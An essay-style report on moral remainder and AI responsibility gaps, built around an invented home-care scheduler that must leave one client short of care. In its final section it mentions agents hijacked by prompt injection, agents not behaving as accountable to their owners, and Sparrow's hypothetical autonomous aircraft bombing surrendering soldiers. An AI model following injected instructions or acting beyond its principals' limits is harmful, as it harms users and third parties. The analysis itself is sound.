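# Responsibility gaps and moral remainder: who answers when an AI chooses among wrongs

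## What is still owed after a choice among wrongs

A moral remainder is what is still owed or fitting after someone has taken the best option open to them and another person has still lost something they had a claim to. Philosophers also call it moral residue. It can be regret, an acknowledgement to the person who lost out, some kind of repair, or steps to keep the same choice from coming up again. Remainders follow tragic choices, in which every option wrongs someone or leaves a serious moral claim unmet. The usual literary example is Agamemnon, in the play by Aeschylus. The goddess Artemis holds the Greek fleet at Aulis with bad weather. A prophet says the ships will sail for Troy only if Agamemnon, their commander, sacrifices his daughter Iphigeneia, so he must fail either her or his expedition.

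Philosophers developed the idea of moral remainder for human choosers, who can feel regret, apologise and make amends. The idea is harder to apply when a machine chooses. A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and no one meets the usual conditions for being responsible for it. The machine is not a moral agent, because it cannot understand moral reasons, act on them and be held to them, and the people around it may have neither foreseen nor controlled what it did. If a learning system faces a tragic choice and chooses as well as anyone could, there may be no fault to answer for, but someone has still lost out. Who, if anyone, owes that person something?

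### Sixty hours for three people

In an invented case, a home-care agency has 60 hours of carers' time to give out each week and has taken on three clients. Ada needs 25 hours, Ben needs 20 and Cora needs 25. Below these thresholds, a client starts to miss meals and medication, and their health drops below the minimum to which each client is entitled. An AI scheduler divides the hours. The company that designed and trained the scheduler is the developer, and the agency that uses it is the deployer.

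The clients need 70 hours in total and the scheduler has only 60, so the shortfalls must add up to at least 10. An equal split of 20 hours each keeps Ben safe but leaves Ada and Cora five hours short apiece. A proportional cut, to roughly 21.4 hours for Ada, 17.1 for Ben and 21.4 for Cora, puts all three below their thresholds. The scheduler can limit the damage to one person by taking all ten hours from a single client. Ben would then keep only half the care he needs, whereas Ada or Cora would keep 60 per cent. Suppose the scheduler gives Ada 25 hours, Ben 20 and Cora 15, and only a tie-break determined that Cora would go short rather than Ada. Suppose also that the figures are right, there are no spare carers this week, and no human planner would have done better.

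### Why a losing obligation does not vanish

The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the remainder its modern form in his 1965 essay *Ethical Consistency*, which compares moral conflict with conflicts of belief and conflicts of desire. A traveller may believe that her train leaves at noon and also, having misread a notice, that it leaves at one. When she finds out which belief is false, she drops it entirely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, Williams held that rationality requires people to see conflicts of belief as eliminable in the end. Conflicts of desire differ because choosing one desire does not show that the other was mistaken. A man who wants to take a job abroad and also wants to stay near his friends may still regret what he gave up after he boards the plane.

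Williams argued that an obligation a person does not act on was still an obligation, and that moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire in this respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) quotes his remark that it is "surely falsifying of moral thought" to insist that one of two conflicting oughts never applied. The decision in Ada's favour did not show that Cora needed only 15 hours, or that she had no claim to the other ten.

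"Dilemma" often has a stricter sense in this literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* defines a genuine dilemma as a case where a person is required to do each of two things, can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. A tragic choice can be less evenly balanced. It may have a best answer, and someone who chooses it may still leave a serious claim unmet. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) builds on Williams and the philosopher Lisa Tessman to say that such choices leave a moral "taint", and argues that some responsibility gaps are therefore welcome.

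### The lorry driver

Williams's best-known example of a feeling that remains once the question of fault is settled comes from another essay, "Moral Luck", in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Sussman's *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* specifies that the driver is sober, attentive and travelling at a safe speed, that his vehicle is in good repair, and that the child darts out in front of him. Anyone who hears about the death will regret it, but the driver also regrets that he killed the child. Williams called this agent-regret, the regret a person feels about what they did or caused, even without fault.

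Wojtowicz writes in *The Purity of Agent-Regret* that a bystander can wish that the child had lived, but only the driver can wish that he had not done it. Guilt and remorse also concern one's own conduct, but they involve fault. A driver who had been speeding would have reason to feel guilty. On Sussman's account, a remorseful person accepts that they chose badly and takes on the duties that follow, such as apology and restitution. He thinks remorse focuses mainly on the act, while guilt focuses mainly on oneself and what one deserves. Agent-regret involves no admission of fault, yet it still moves the driver to make amends. Sussman reads Williams as holding that the driver must do this personally, and that payments from a common insurance fund could not replace his own efforts. If that is right, at least some of the moral remainder cannot pass to anyone else.

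Wojtowicz cites firing squads as evidence that people care about their own part in a death, separately from the death itself. Squads often load one gun with a blank, and no rifleman knows who has it. The practice would be pointless if a rifleman could regret only the execution. A companion article, *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect*, discusses a real driver, whom Wojtowicz calls Patricia, who killed a motorcyclist after the sun blinded her. She could not bear her friends' assurances that it was "just an accident". Wojtowicz assumes for the sake of argument that she was not at fault, and suggests that her friends failed to comfort her because they spoke of the death as something that had merely happened and left out that she had done it.

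Whether agent-regret is rational is harder to settle. In *Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck*, MacKenzie discusses Nick Flynn, who tripped on a shoelace in Cambridge's Fitzwilliam Museum in 2006 and smashed some Qing vases. Most people would tell Flynn not to reproach himself, but they would think less of him if he felt nothing. MacKenzie argues that agent-regret belongs to a social practice for coping with bad luck, and that people should judge it by the norms of that practice. Sussman defends it as a rational attitude in its own right. On either view, the driver still has something to do for the child's parents.

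The lorry driver did not know that a child would run out, but in the home-care case, anyone who reads the scheduler's figures on Monday knows that a client will go short of care by Sunday. This makes the case closer to Agamemnon's. Wojtowicz mostly leaves such cases aside because knowingly choosing the regrettable thing raises further issues, though he expects his analysis to extend to them.

### The obvious question and the tragic question

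Fives (2024), in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, identifies a gap in Williams's account. Even if an obligation can be one reason among others and can be outweighed by them, the account still needs to explain why anyone should regret not acting on it, since people often set aside good reasons without regret.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum offers one candidate for that step. In *The Costs of Tragedy* (2000), she distinguishes the obvious question of what to do from the tragic question of whether "any of the alternatives open to us [is] free from serious moral wrongdoing". Cost-benefit analysis helps with the obvious question, but it doesn't help anyone pose or answer the tragic one. Nussbaum argues that it often hides the tragedy by making it seem that there was only one question to ask.

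She connects the tragic question with citizens' basic entitlements, the kind a constitution might guarantee. Her wider theory, the capabilities approach, judges a society by what each person is actually able to do and be. For each basic capability, such as bodily health, it sets a threshold, a minimum that each person is entitled to reach. Suppose that the scheduler only maximises the total benefit of the hours. Then 25, 20 and 15 may be the highest-scoring answer, and the total already accounts for Cora's lost ten hours. Now add three separate requirements: at least 25 hours for Ada, at least 20 for Ben and at least 25 for Cora. No division of 60 hours satisfies all three. The best division stays the same, but the answer to the tragic question is no, and Ada's good health does not make up for Cora's shortfall. Tessman has a similar idea, which she calls non-negotiable requirements. Breaking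 one causes a loss that no one should have to bear and that no benefit elsewhere counterbalances.

That makes Fives's further step more concrete. Cora was entitled to her ten hours, whereas an ordinary defeated reason, such as the pleasure of a walk one did not take, involves nothing that anyone was entitled to.

Nussbaum's own argument for facing the tragic question is that it helps people think about how to design a society in which such choices arise less often. The American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus had made a related point in "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980). She called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in every circumstance. By that test the agency's three duties are consistent, since a world with 70 carer-hours satisfies them all. The conflict therefore comes from the circumstances rather than the rules, and circumstances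 can change. Marcus concluded that people ought to arrange their lives and institutions to minimize such conflicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dilemmas observes that knowing the rules agree in some other world doesn't comfort someone in a dilemma. That is true for this week's rota, but adding ten carer-hours to next month's budget would remove the conflict.

### Four parts of a remainder

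Writers on the subject tend to discuss regret, apology, compensation and reform together. This report uses its own division and treats the four separately, because a person or an organisation may be able to offer one but not another.

One part is a feeling. In Agamemnon or the lorry driver it is agent-regret, and it belongs to whoever made the choice.

The person who lost out is also owed acknowledgement. Sussman describes a doctor who rightly neglects one patient to treat several others. She may owe it to him to explain why she put their needs first and to listen to his protests, and she may do well not to defend herself against his anger. In doing so, she does not admit any fault. For Cora, acknowledgement would mean somebody telling her that she needed 25 hours and got 15, and explaining why.

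Repair involves more than words. Sussman's doctor may make extra efforts for the neglected patient later, and Sussman considers the idea that a person's claim to help grows stronger each time they are justifiably passed over. On that view, Cora should get priority over Ada in the scheduler's next tie. But repair has limits, since ten extra hours next week will not undo a fall Cora suffered this week while trying to wash alone.

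Marcus and Nussbaum stress prevention, which concerns the future and mainly benefits other people. If the agency finds ten more hours in the spring, they will help whoever its clients are then, and Cora may not be one of them.

In practice, each of these parts can be provided without the others. An insurance fund can pay without feeling anything, a sincere letter can acknowledge a loss without repairing anything, and an agency can reform its budget without ever telling Cora what happened. The list omits blame because nobody in the basic case has done anything blameworthy.

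### Two arguments that no wrong was done

Kant, John Stuart Mill and the British philosopher W. D. Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory should not allow genuine dilemmas. One logical argument for their view uses O for "ought", C for "can", and a, b and c for giving Ada, Ben and Cora their full hours.

1. O(a), O(b) and O(c).
2. It is not the case that C(a and b and c), because there are only 60 hours.
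3. If O(a), O(b) and O(c), then O(a and b and c). This is the agglomeration principle: duties to do each of several things add up to a duty to do them all.
4. If O(a and b and c), then C(a and b and c). This is the principle that "ought" implies "can".

Lines 1 and 3 imply that the agency has a duty to serve all three clients in full. By line 4, it must then be able to do so, which contradicts line 2. Opponents of dilemmas resolve the contradiction by rejecting line 1 and conclude that the agency never had all three duties.

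Williams rejected agglomeration instead, holding that each duty can bind on its own even though nothing requires the impossible combination. Others, including the logician E. J. Lemmon, took dilemmas to show that "ought" does not always imply "can". Either reply blocks the argument, but the encyclopedia's entry on dilemmas presents a second argument, which it describes as harder to escape. If the agency gives Ada and Ben their full hours, Cora unavoidably goes short. If a duty to do something carries over to whatever doing it brings about, then the agency is both required to leave Cora short and forbidden to do so. Defenders of dilemmas commonly deny that duties carry over in this way. They need a reason that does not already assume dilemmas exist, since otherwise the two sides have only reached a standoff.

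The other argument is consequentialist, meaning that it judges acts by their results. Danaher illustrates it with a physician who can save either an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old. Comparing the quality-adjusted life years at stake (years of life weighted by health) may show that the duty to save one patient outweighs the duty to save the other. A physician who follows the stronger duty wrongs no one. By the same reasoning, Cora was unlucky, but the schedule did not wrong her.

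Williams's defenders reply by pointing to what someone who holds such a view would have to tell the person who made the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Williams describes a ship's officer who beats drowning people away from an overcrowded lifeboat and so saves as many as possible. A consistent opponent of Williams would have to tell him not to give it a second thought, which seems a terrible thing to say. But an army medic who amputates a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic will feel intense regret over the pain and will rightly think that she did nothing wrong. The officer's anguish alone cannot show that he wronged anybody, because insisting that it is remorse, and not regret like the medic's, assumes the point in dispute.

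Symmetrical cases at first seem to help the defenders more, because Ada's claim and Cora's rest on the same rule, and a rule cannot override itself. Opponents reply that the duty in such cases is only to help one or the other. If two people are drowning and a rescuer can reach only one, few would say that she does wrong whichever she saves. This is the most difficult comparison for anyone who thinks that Cora was wronged. But a passing swimmer has promised neither stranger anything, whereas the agency took Cora on as a client and assessed her need at 25 hours. The agency is more like a pool that sold tickets to both swimmers and put only one lifeguard on duty, which is open to complaint even if the lifeguard did everything right.

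In *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal*, Cholbi (2016) takes no position on whether genuine dilemmas exist. He argues that people deliberating must proceed as if every conflict had a solution, much as scientists proceed as if their knowledge could be unified. When they find no solution, their deliberation has fallen short of its aim, and self-reproach makes sense for that reason. A scheduling team that took this view would keep looking for the missing ten hours without first having to decide whether genuine dilemmas exist.

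Even if the opponents are right that Cora was not wronged, most of the remainder survives. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013), which argues on the opponents' side, grants that setting aside an obligation may leave a residue that calls for an explanation, an apology or an effort to compensate. Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a trivial promise in order to help a person in need should still make it up to the promisee. So somebody would still have to explain the schedule to Cora, make up her hours where possible and try to find more carers, and it would still matter who. Regret would be appropriate but remorse would not, and Cora would have no grounds for resentment. Strict consequentialism would leave her with less, because explanation and repair would be worth providing only when they did more good than the alternatives, and her ten lost hours would give her no stronger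 claim next week than Ada's.

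## The argument that learning systems leave nobody responsible

The argument that learning machines create responsibility gaps goes back to Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which introduced the term. Matthias started from how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does if it works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it has a flaw. The manual gives the operator control of the machine by telling her what it will do. For simple things, common knowledge takes the place of a manual. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is.

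Sometimes neither the operator nor the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias imagines a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio. The signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would blame the technician, and society absorbs the loss as it does with other accidents.

Now suppose the vehicle steers itself and learns. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses them to choose a route. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the technician did not direct it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered after it landed.

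### Control and foresight

Matthias relies on two conditions that philosophers usually place on moral responsibility. The control condition requires that a person can decide freely and choose from a suitable set of alternative actions. The epistemic condition requires that they know the particular facts surrounding what they do. Matthias treats both as parts of having control. He applies them to the consequences of an action as well as the action itself, so a responsible person must also have some foresight.

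A person can meet one condition without the other. A passenger who sees a crash coming has foresight but no control. A pharmacist who hands over a bottle that the factory mislabelled controls what she does but does not know it is the wrong drug. Often both are missing. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* gives the example of a wheel coming off a moving car. If the driver was careful, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the failure, she is blameless for the damage.

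Matthias's argument then runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and enough foresight of it.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine do not have enough control over what it does, or enough foresight of it.
3. The machine is not responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for what it does.

He says little about step 3, because his subject is the human side of the relationship. He also limits the conclusion to a growing class of machine actions.

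Most of the article defends step 2 by describing how a programmer loses control in stages. She writes every instruction in a conventional program, so she can explain how it works and find her mistakes. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so she has to infer its behaviour from tests. With reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, the learning can continue after the machine goes into service, so the system may no longer behave as it did when she tested it.

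Matthias describes an office tower with 90 floors and 16 lifts. During a week-long conference on floor 34, the control system should learn to leave idle lifts there, and it should stop doing so afterwards. It can only learn this by trial and error, so its maker has to permit some errors. In a related example, a learning lift strands an executive for half an hour and he misses an important meeting. The maker may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but can't predict from this who will be left waiting on a given day. Matthias therefore rejects statistical prediction as an answer. Even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, he writes, that is no guarantee against a particular error.

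Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. He concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer who does not properly warn buyers of the dangers might still be responsible for selling the lift in his example. He calls this "a different point", but his critics have built much of their case on points like it.

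### Sparrow's three candidates

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applied similar reasoning to war. In its central case, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It has not mistaken its target or misread its orders. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be charged when the aircraft does it.

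Sparrow first considers the programmers. Blaming them would be fair if they had been negligent, but they may not have been. If they told the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the people who sent it into battle anyway took on that risk. Sparrow's main reason for not blaming the programmers is that an autonomous system can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

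The commanding officer seems to be the remaining candidate. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts that some shells will land off target, and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow thinks the same reasoning may apply to weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it, and at some point it becomes unfair to hold the officer responsible.

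Sparrow argues that the machine itself cannot be held responsible, because people must be able to punish a responsible agent, and punishment requires suffering. An army could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but that would not be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way others found morally compelling. People would also have to feel that they had seriously wronged the robot if it later turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever meet this standard. Any that did would be moral persons, so sending them to war in place of human soldiers would still put persons at risk.

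He compares robot weapons with child soldiers. Child soldiers are too autonomous for their commanders to control fully, but they do not understand the moral significance of their actions well enough to be responsible for them. The comparison shows that such intermediate agents can exist, but it is less clear that their commanders escape responsibility. Few people would say that an officer who sends armed children into a village bears no responsibility for the villagers they kill, even if he could not have said which ones would die.

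Matthias thinks that society cannot do without learning machines, but Sparrow concludes that armies should not deploy fully autonomous weapons. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if somebody can be responsible for the deaths in it, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who that person is and why they acted as they did. Requiring a human to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a time, but Sparrow expects the speed of combat to push armies into dropping this requirement. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may depend on an AI system to tell friend from foe.

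### Four gaps under one name

"Responsibility" can mean either being at fault or owing someone an explanation. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) separates four problems that often share a name.

A culpability gap exists when nobody is blameworthy for a harm. One example is an avoidable road crash, involving an automated driving system, that no individual could have predicted or prevented. Matthias and Sparrow were concerned with this gap. A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain their own reasons and actions to others. For instance, a doctor who relies on an opaque system may be unable to explain her diagnosis to a patient.

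A public accountability gap exists when public bodies cannot explain their decisions to citizens. This can happen when a government bases decisions on a private company's AI system, because outsiders find it harder to examine the work of the company's analysts. An active responsibility gap exists when, before any harm occurs, people who design or use AI are not aware enough of their duty to prevent it, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil that duty. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention engineers and managers who look only at the technical benefits.

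A human who drew up the same home-care schedule would be blameless too, so the case involves no culpability gap of the kind Sparrow describes. But a human planner could at least tell Cora how they broke the tie between her and Ada. If the agency's manager can say only that the software decided, Cora faces a moral accountability gap. Someone may still owe her something even if nobody is to blame.

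Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that the culpability gap predates learning machines. Large organisations were already causing harms to which many people contributed and for which no individual seemed to be at fault, which is known as the problem of many hands. An automated car adds more contributors, since its behaviour may depend on the driver, the manufacturer, a software supplier, a machine-learning company, several public agencies and data from other drivers.

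The book chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) distinguishes responsibility gaps from the problem of many hands. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was badly designed. Several people were responsible, and it was difficult to work out how responsible each one was. In other cases one person is responsible but cannot be found, as when a pedestrian steps in chewing gum that a stranger dropped. A responsibility gap in Matthias's sense would remain even if an investigator knew everything about the case, because nobody would be responsible.

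### Risks known only in kind

The most common objection to step 2 is that people can be at fault for harms they did not specifically foresee. The philosophers Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argue that the standards of negligence and recklessness already cover the vast majority of supposed gaps. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and goes ahead anyway. A negligent person fails to take reasonable care to find out about risks or reduce them.

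Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, describes an engineer who builds an autonomous vehicle that she can neither control nor precisely predict once she has sent it out. She makes no effort to anticipate or reduce the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. Königs thinks she is plainly responsible, and that even believers in responsibility gaps ought to agree.

His example exposes an ambiguity in Matthias's argument. If step 1 requires foresight of the particular act, it is false in ordinary life, since people blame a drunk driver even though he does not know whom he will hit. If it requires only foresight of the kind of harm, step 2 is often false. The maker of a learning lift knows that it will sometimes leave people waiting, and Sparrow's officer knows that an autonomous weapon may attack people it should not. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich similarly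 argues that an officer who cannot control a particular harm may still control the risk of it by deciding whether to deploy the weapon.

Suppose that instead of breaking the tie between Ada and Cora at random, the scheduler cuts Cora's hours because her brother is listed at her address. It has learned from old records that clients who share an address with a relative report fewer missed meals, but Cora's brother moved out in March. Nobody at the agency or the developer predicted this mistake, but both knew that a system trained on old records can pick up patterns that no longer hold. If neither had checked for such patterns or kept the records up to date, failing to foresee this particular mistake would not excuse them.

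Defenders of the gap reply that some outputs remain unpredictable even when everyone takes due care. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes a strong version of this reply, in which learning systems are unpredictable in principle, so blaming anyone for what the systems do is unjust in principle, unless people suitably constrain them. This version is too strong because it would excuse a careless engineer. A weaker version, limited to cases where everyone has taken due care, avoids that problem. Suppose the developer had tested hundreds of patterns and the agency had updated its records every month, but the scheduler had still combined two harmless facts about Cora in a way that no reasonable test would have caught. Nobody would have been negligent or reckless, but Cora would still have lost ten hours because of the mistake.

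Matthias gives the example of a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. Its designers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but in exchange it more often tells healthy people that they are ill. They have done the best they can and have made its limits known. Having a person check every result would remove the problem, but the program exists because nobody is available to do this. Matthias comments that society as a whole has decided to use a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks.

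Königs doubts that even these cases support the argument. Ordinary machines also cause harm after everyone has taken due care, as the careful driver's wheel did, and nobody calls that a responsibility gap. Defenders would have to describe human conduct that is blameless when an autonomous system causes the damage but would have been blameworthy had a conventional machine caused it. Königs finds that they have not done so. Himmelreich proposes a different test, under which there is a gap if nobody is responsible for what the machine did but a human who had done the same thing would have been. By this test, the bombing of the surrendering soldiers counts as a gap but the Mars accident does not. Königs objects that the test does not specify what the imagined human knew and intended. This hardly matters for Sparrow's bombing, since he stipulates that the aircraft knew what it was doing. It matters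 a good deal for the mistake about Cora's brother, because a planner who relied on an apparently reliable address card would be blameless, while one who had heard that the brother had moved out would not.

The negligence reply therefore defeats the general claim that unpredictability excuses everyone, and leaves a smaller class of harms that occur despite due care. The size of that class depends on how much care people must take. Many of the scheduler's mistakes will be blameless if the agency may use it after a week of testing, but far fewer will be if the agency must first show that errors are rare and that a person can correct them in time. The Irish Times (2023) reported Matthias's later view that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, along with rich people who can afford to ignore rules. That part of the problem has more to do with their power than with whether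 anyone can predict what a learning system will do.

Fewer writers attack step 3. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* challenges the assumption that the systems cannot be responsible, and the philosopher Christian List has suggested treating some of them rather like companies and other group agents. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* replies that it makes sense to hold something responsible only if people's moral reactions can affect it, and they cannot affect today's machines. The chapter leaves open whether a future machine could meet that condition, but adds that meeting it would not be enough. For example, nobody holds a dog morally responsible for knocking over a vase, even though it can feel pain.

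### Whether anything is missing

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that a harm can be nobody's fault without leaving a responsibility gap. As Danaher summarises the argument, if responsibility can be traced to a human, people can hold that human responsible and there is no gap. If it cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame, then the demand that somebody be responsible is mistaken, so there is still no gap. When a landslide kills a hiker, the family may be angry and have nobody to blame, but no one would call that a responsibility gap.

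Part of this disagreement is about what "responsibility gap" means. For Königs, a gap exists whenever a system's autonomy leaves nobody responsible for what it does, whether or not anyone wants a culprit. By that definition, the case in which Tigard finds nothing missing is a gap, though perhaps a harmless one. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer also require that holding somebody responsible would be appropriate, and Tigard can deny outright that a gap of that kind exists.

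There is also a substantive disagreement about the comparison with natural disasters. Unlike the relatives of landslide victims, the relatives of the soldiers in Sparrow's example lost them to an aircraft that people built and sent to war. If no one can now answer for the deaths, that is because of an arrangement those people chose. Tigard could reply that there are then humans to hold responsible. This is a good reply, but it gives up the comparison, and the argument then depends on whether responsibility can be traced back to those humans well enough.

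Tigard thinks that existing practices can manage this, either through measures against designers, programmers and users after the event or through improvements to the technology. *Mele's Digital Zygote*, a 2025 article on developers' responsibility for neural networks, objects to both. Because neural networks are opaque, it is hard to ensure that measures against a designer correspond to harm the network actually caused. Debugging the network is sensible, but it does nothing to stop developers from releasing unsafe products. On opacity, Tigard argues that competent adults often cannot give adequate reasons for their decisions either. That helps to show that opacity alone does not rule out responsibility, but not how to distinguish a careful developer from a careless one, which the negligence reply requires.

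Others depart further from Matthias, in different ways. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that the use of AI produces an abundance of responsibility, because many people can be answerable for the same harm without being at fault. Danaher accepts that there are gaps and welcomes some of them. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, also accepts that gaps exist but denies that they are new or that they threaten anything people ought to care about, arguing that practices of blame and punishment were badly flawed before AI.

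### Being responsible and holding responsible

The debate has gone on for two decades with little agreement. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), Oimann and Tollon trace this to an older dispute over which comes first, being responsible or holding someone responsible. On the theory they call response-independent, a person is responsible because of facts about them, such as their control and knowledge, and blame is appropriate only if it fits those facts. The British philosopher Peter Strawson reversed the order in his 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". On the response-dependent theory that grew out of it, people are responsible because of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and the practices built around them.

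If most people began to blame toddlers for breaking promises, a response-independent theorist could say that the blame was mistaken because toddlers lack the necessary capacities. A response-dependent theorist cannot appeal to capacities so directly, and usually says that blame must also be fitting. But the response-dependent theory makes it easier to see how standards of responsibility could change along with the things people build and use.

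Oimann and Tollon sorted seven authors by the language they use. Sparrow and the political theorist Heather Roff believe in gaps and start from capacities such as autonomy and control. Danaher, Himmelreich and Steven Kraaijeveld also start from capacities but, as Oimann and Tollon read them, do not think that AI leaves a gap. Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh start from social practices and also deny the gap. None of the seven starts from practices and believes in gaps. The sample is small, and some placements are debatable. Danaher's work on people's desire for retribution suggests an interest in practices, but Oimann and Tollon group him with those who start from capacities because he defines responsibility in those terms.

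The classification explains why Sparrow and Tigard rarely address each other's arguments. Sparrow looks for a person with enough control, finds none and concludes that nobody is responsible. Tigard sees responsibility practices as flexible enough to have adapted to new kinds of agent before, and expects them to adapt again. Himmelreich's objection is harder for Sparrow to set aside because Himmelreich accepts that responsibility requires control but argues that the officer had control over the risk.

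How much weight to give evidence about what ordinary people think depends on which of the two theories one accepts. In two experiments with 780 participants, *In the loop, out of sync* asked how responsible different parties were after an AI triage system misclassified a hospital patient, who then died. Participants rated the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it. Whether the nurse had to authorise each decision or only step in when necessary made little difference to the ratings. In the second experiment, some participants read about a system that reliably followed the reasons people considered decisive and whose behaviour could be traced to someone who understood it. Others read about a system that failed these requirements, and they blamed the IT staff and the board more but did not rate the nurse or the system significantly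 differently.

Those participants were at least willing to blame people for bad design. A response-dependent theorist can treat this as evidence of how the practice works, while a response-independent theorist will ask whether the board had the control and knowledge that would justify the blame. *Find the Gap* gives Tigard some support by pointing out that people regularly hold each other responsible despite gaps in knowledge and control. But it argues that Tigard does not explain what justifies these practices, and suggests that they are justified because they help people become more responsible agents. On that view, blaming the hospital board makes sense partly because it may make the next board more careful.

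### Language-model agents

Matthias wrote about lifts and robot pets, but much of the recent discussion concerns language-model agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with tools such as email, web browsers and payment systems. These agents fit his argument only in part, because the most troubling machines he describes keep rewriting themselves while they work, whereas a language model's weights usually stay fixed once it is in use. Its developer can test it before release and monitor it afterwards. But an agent's actions also depend on the text it reads, and no developer can test it on every email and web page it might come across.

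*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's reasoning to these agents. Neither the developer nor even the user who wrote the prompt can predict what an agent will do. The agent may depart from the prompt because its goals differ from the user's, it makes something up, it makes an error, or a third party has hidden instructions in the material it reads (prompt injection). So an agent might commit a crime for which nobody is responsible.

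The control condition never required complete control of the agent, so the article's observation that everyone involved lacks it does not show that nobody is responsible. The causes the article lists are also well-known types of failure. If the home-care agency lets an agent cancel visits on the strength of incoming emails, with no human check, and a malicious email cancels Cora's, the agency can hardly excuse itself by saying it did not foresee that particular email. Monitoring weakens the excuse further over time. A developer who could not reasonably have anticipated a new kind of failure in January has less of an excuse if it happens again in March, after the January incident appeared in the logs. Matthias's argument then applies only to a new failure that careful testing did not reveal and that monitoring caught too late.

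Even when somebody is at fault, it can be hard to say who. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) observes that people tend to treat an agent's owner as the responsible party, but agents do not reliably behave as if they were accountable to their owners. The company that trained the model may also have left it open to manipulation. When several agents trigger one another's actions, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers, and the paper calls clarifying it "a central unresolved challenge". Such cases are closer to the ferry disaster than to Sparrow's bomber, because several people may be responsible, with too little information to say what each of them should answer for.

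*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a way to trace the causes of an agent's mistakes. It divides the agent into the language model, the tools and a wrapper, which is the program that coordinates them. Whatever receives information is responsible for accepting it and passing it on. If the model recommends an action, the wrapper is responsible for carrying it out, and if a tool returns false results, the wrapper is responsible for rejecting them. This responsibility is causal, and the wrapper is not a moral agent. The scheme can show where in the system a mistake should have been caught, but an investigator would still have to find out who built or ran that part and whether they had taken enough care.

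Some agents may have nobody behind them to find. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers owners who hide behind shell companies or decentralised networks, and owners who die while their agents continue to run. A better investigation might identify the hidden owner, as it might the stranger who dropped the chewing gum. An AIhub essay adds that people can use the word "autonomous" to deflect responsibility, by treating a system's ability to work unsupervised as if it were moral agency. A dead owner may have foreseen exactly what her agent would do and been fully to blame for starting it, but she cannot explain or repair anything it does now.

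## Which human choice the remainder attaches to

Matthias, Sparrow and most of their critics argue about fault, but Cora can lose her ten hours whether or not anyone is at fault, as four versions of her week show.

In two versions the agency has all 70 hours, so nobody needs to go short. In one, a human planner skims Cora's file and types 15 instead of 25; in the other, the scheduler cuts her to 15 because it relies on her brother's old address. In the remaining two versions the agency has only 60 hours, and either a planner or the scheduler chooses 25, 20 and 15, which no other schedule could improve on.

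| Version | Who is at fault | What someone owes Cora |
|---|---|---|
| A planner makes a mistake | The planner, if she was careless | An admission, an apology and the missing hours |
| The scheduler makes a mistake | The developer or the agency, if either took too little care; otherwise nobody | An admission, an explanation and the missing hours |
| A planner picks the best of several wrongs | Nobody | An explanation, whatever repair is possible and an effort to prevent a repeat |
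| The scheduler picks the best of several wrongs | Nobody | The same as when a planner does it |

Cora's claim in the last two versions rests on her assessed need and on the agency's decision to take her on as a client. Neither changes when the agency replaces its planner with software. Otherwise, an agency could end its obligations to clients by buying a program. The planner might have regretted leaving Cora short. Even if no one feels that regret once the planner is gone, Cora still has a claim to an explanation.

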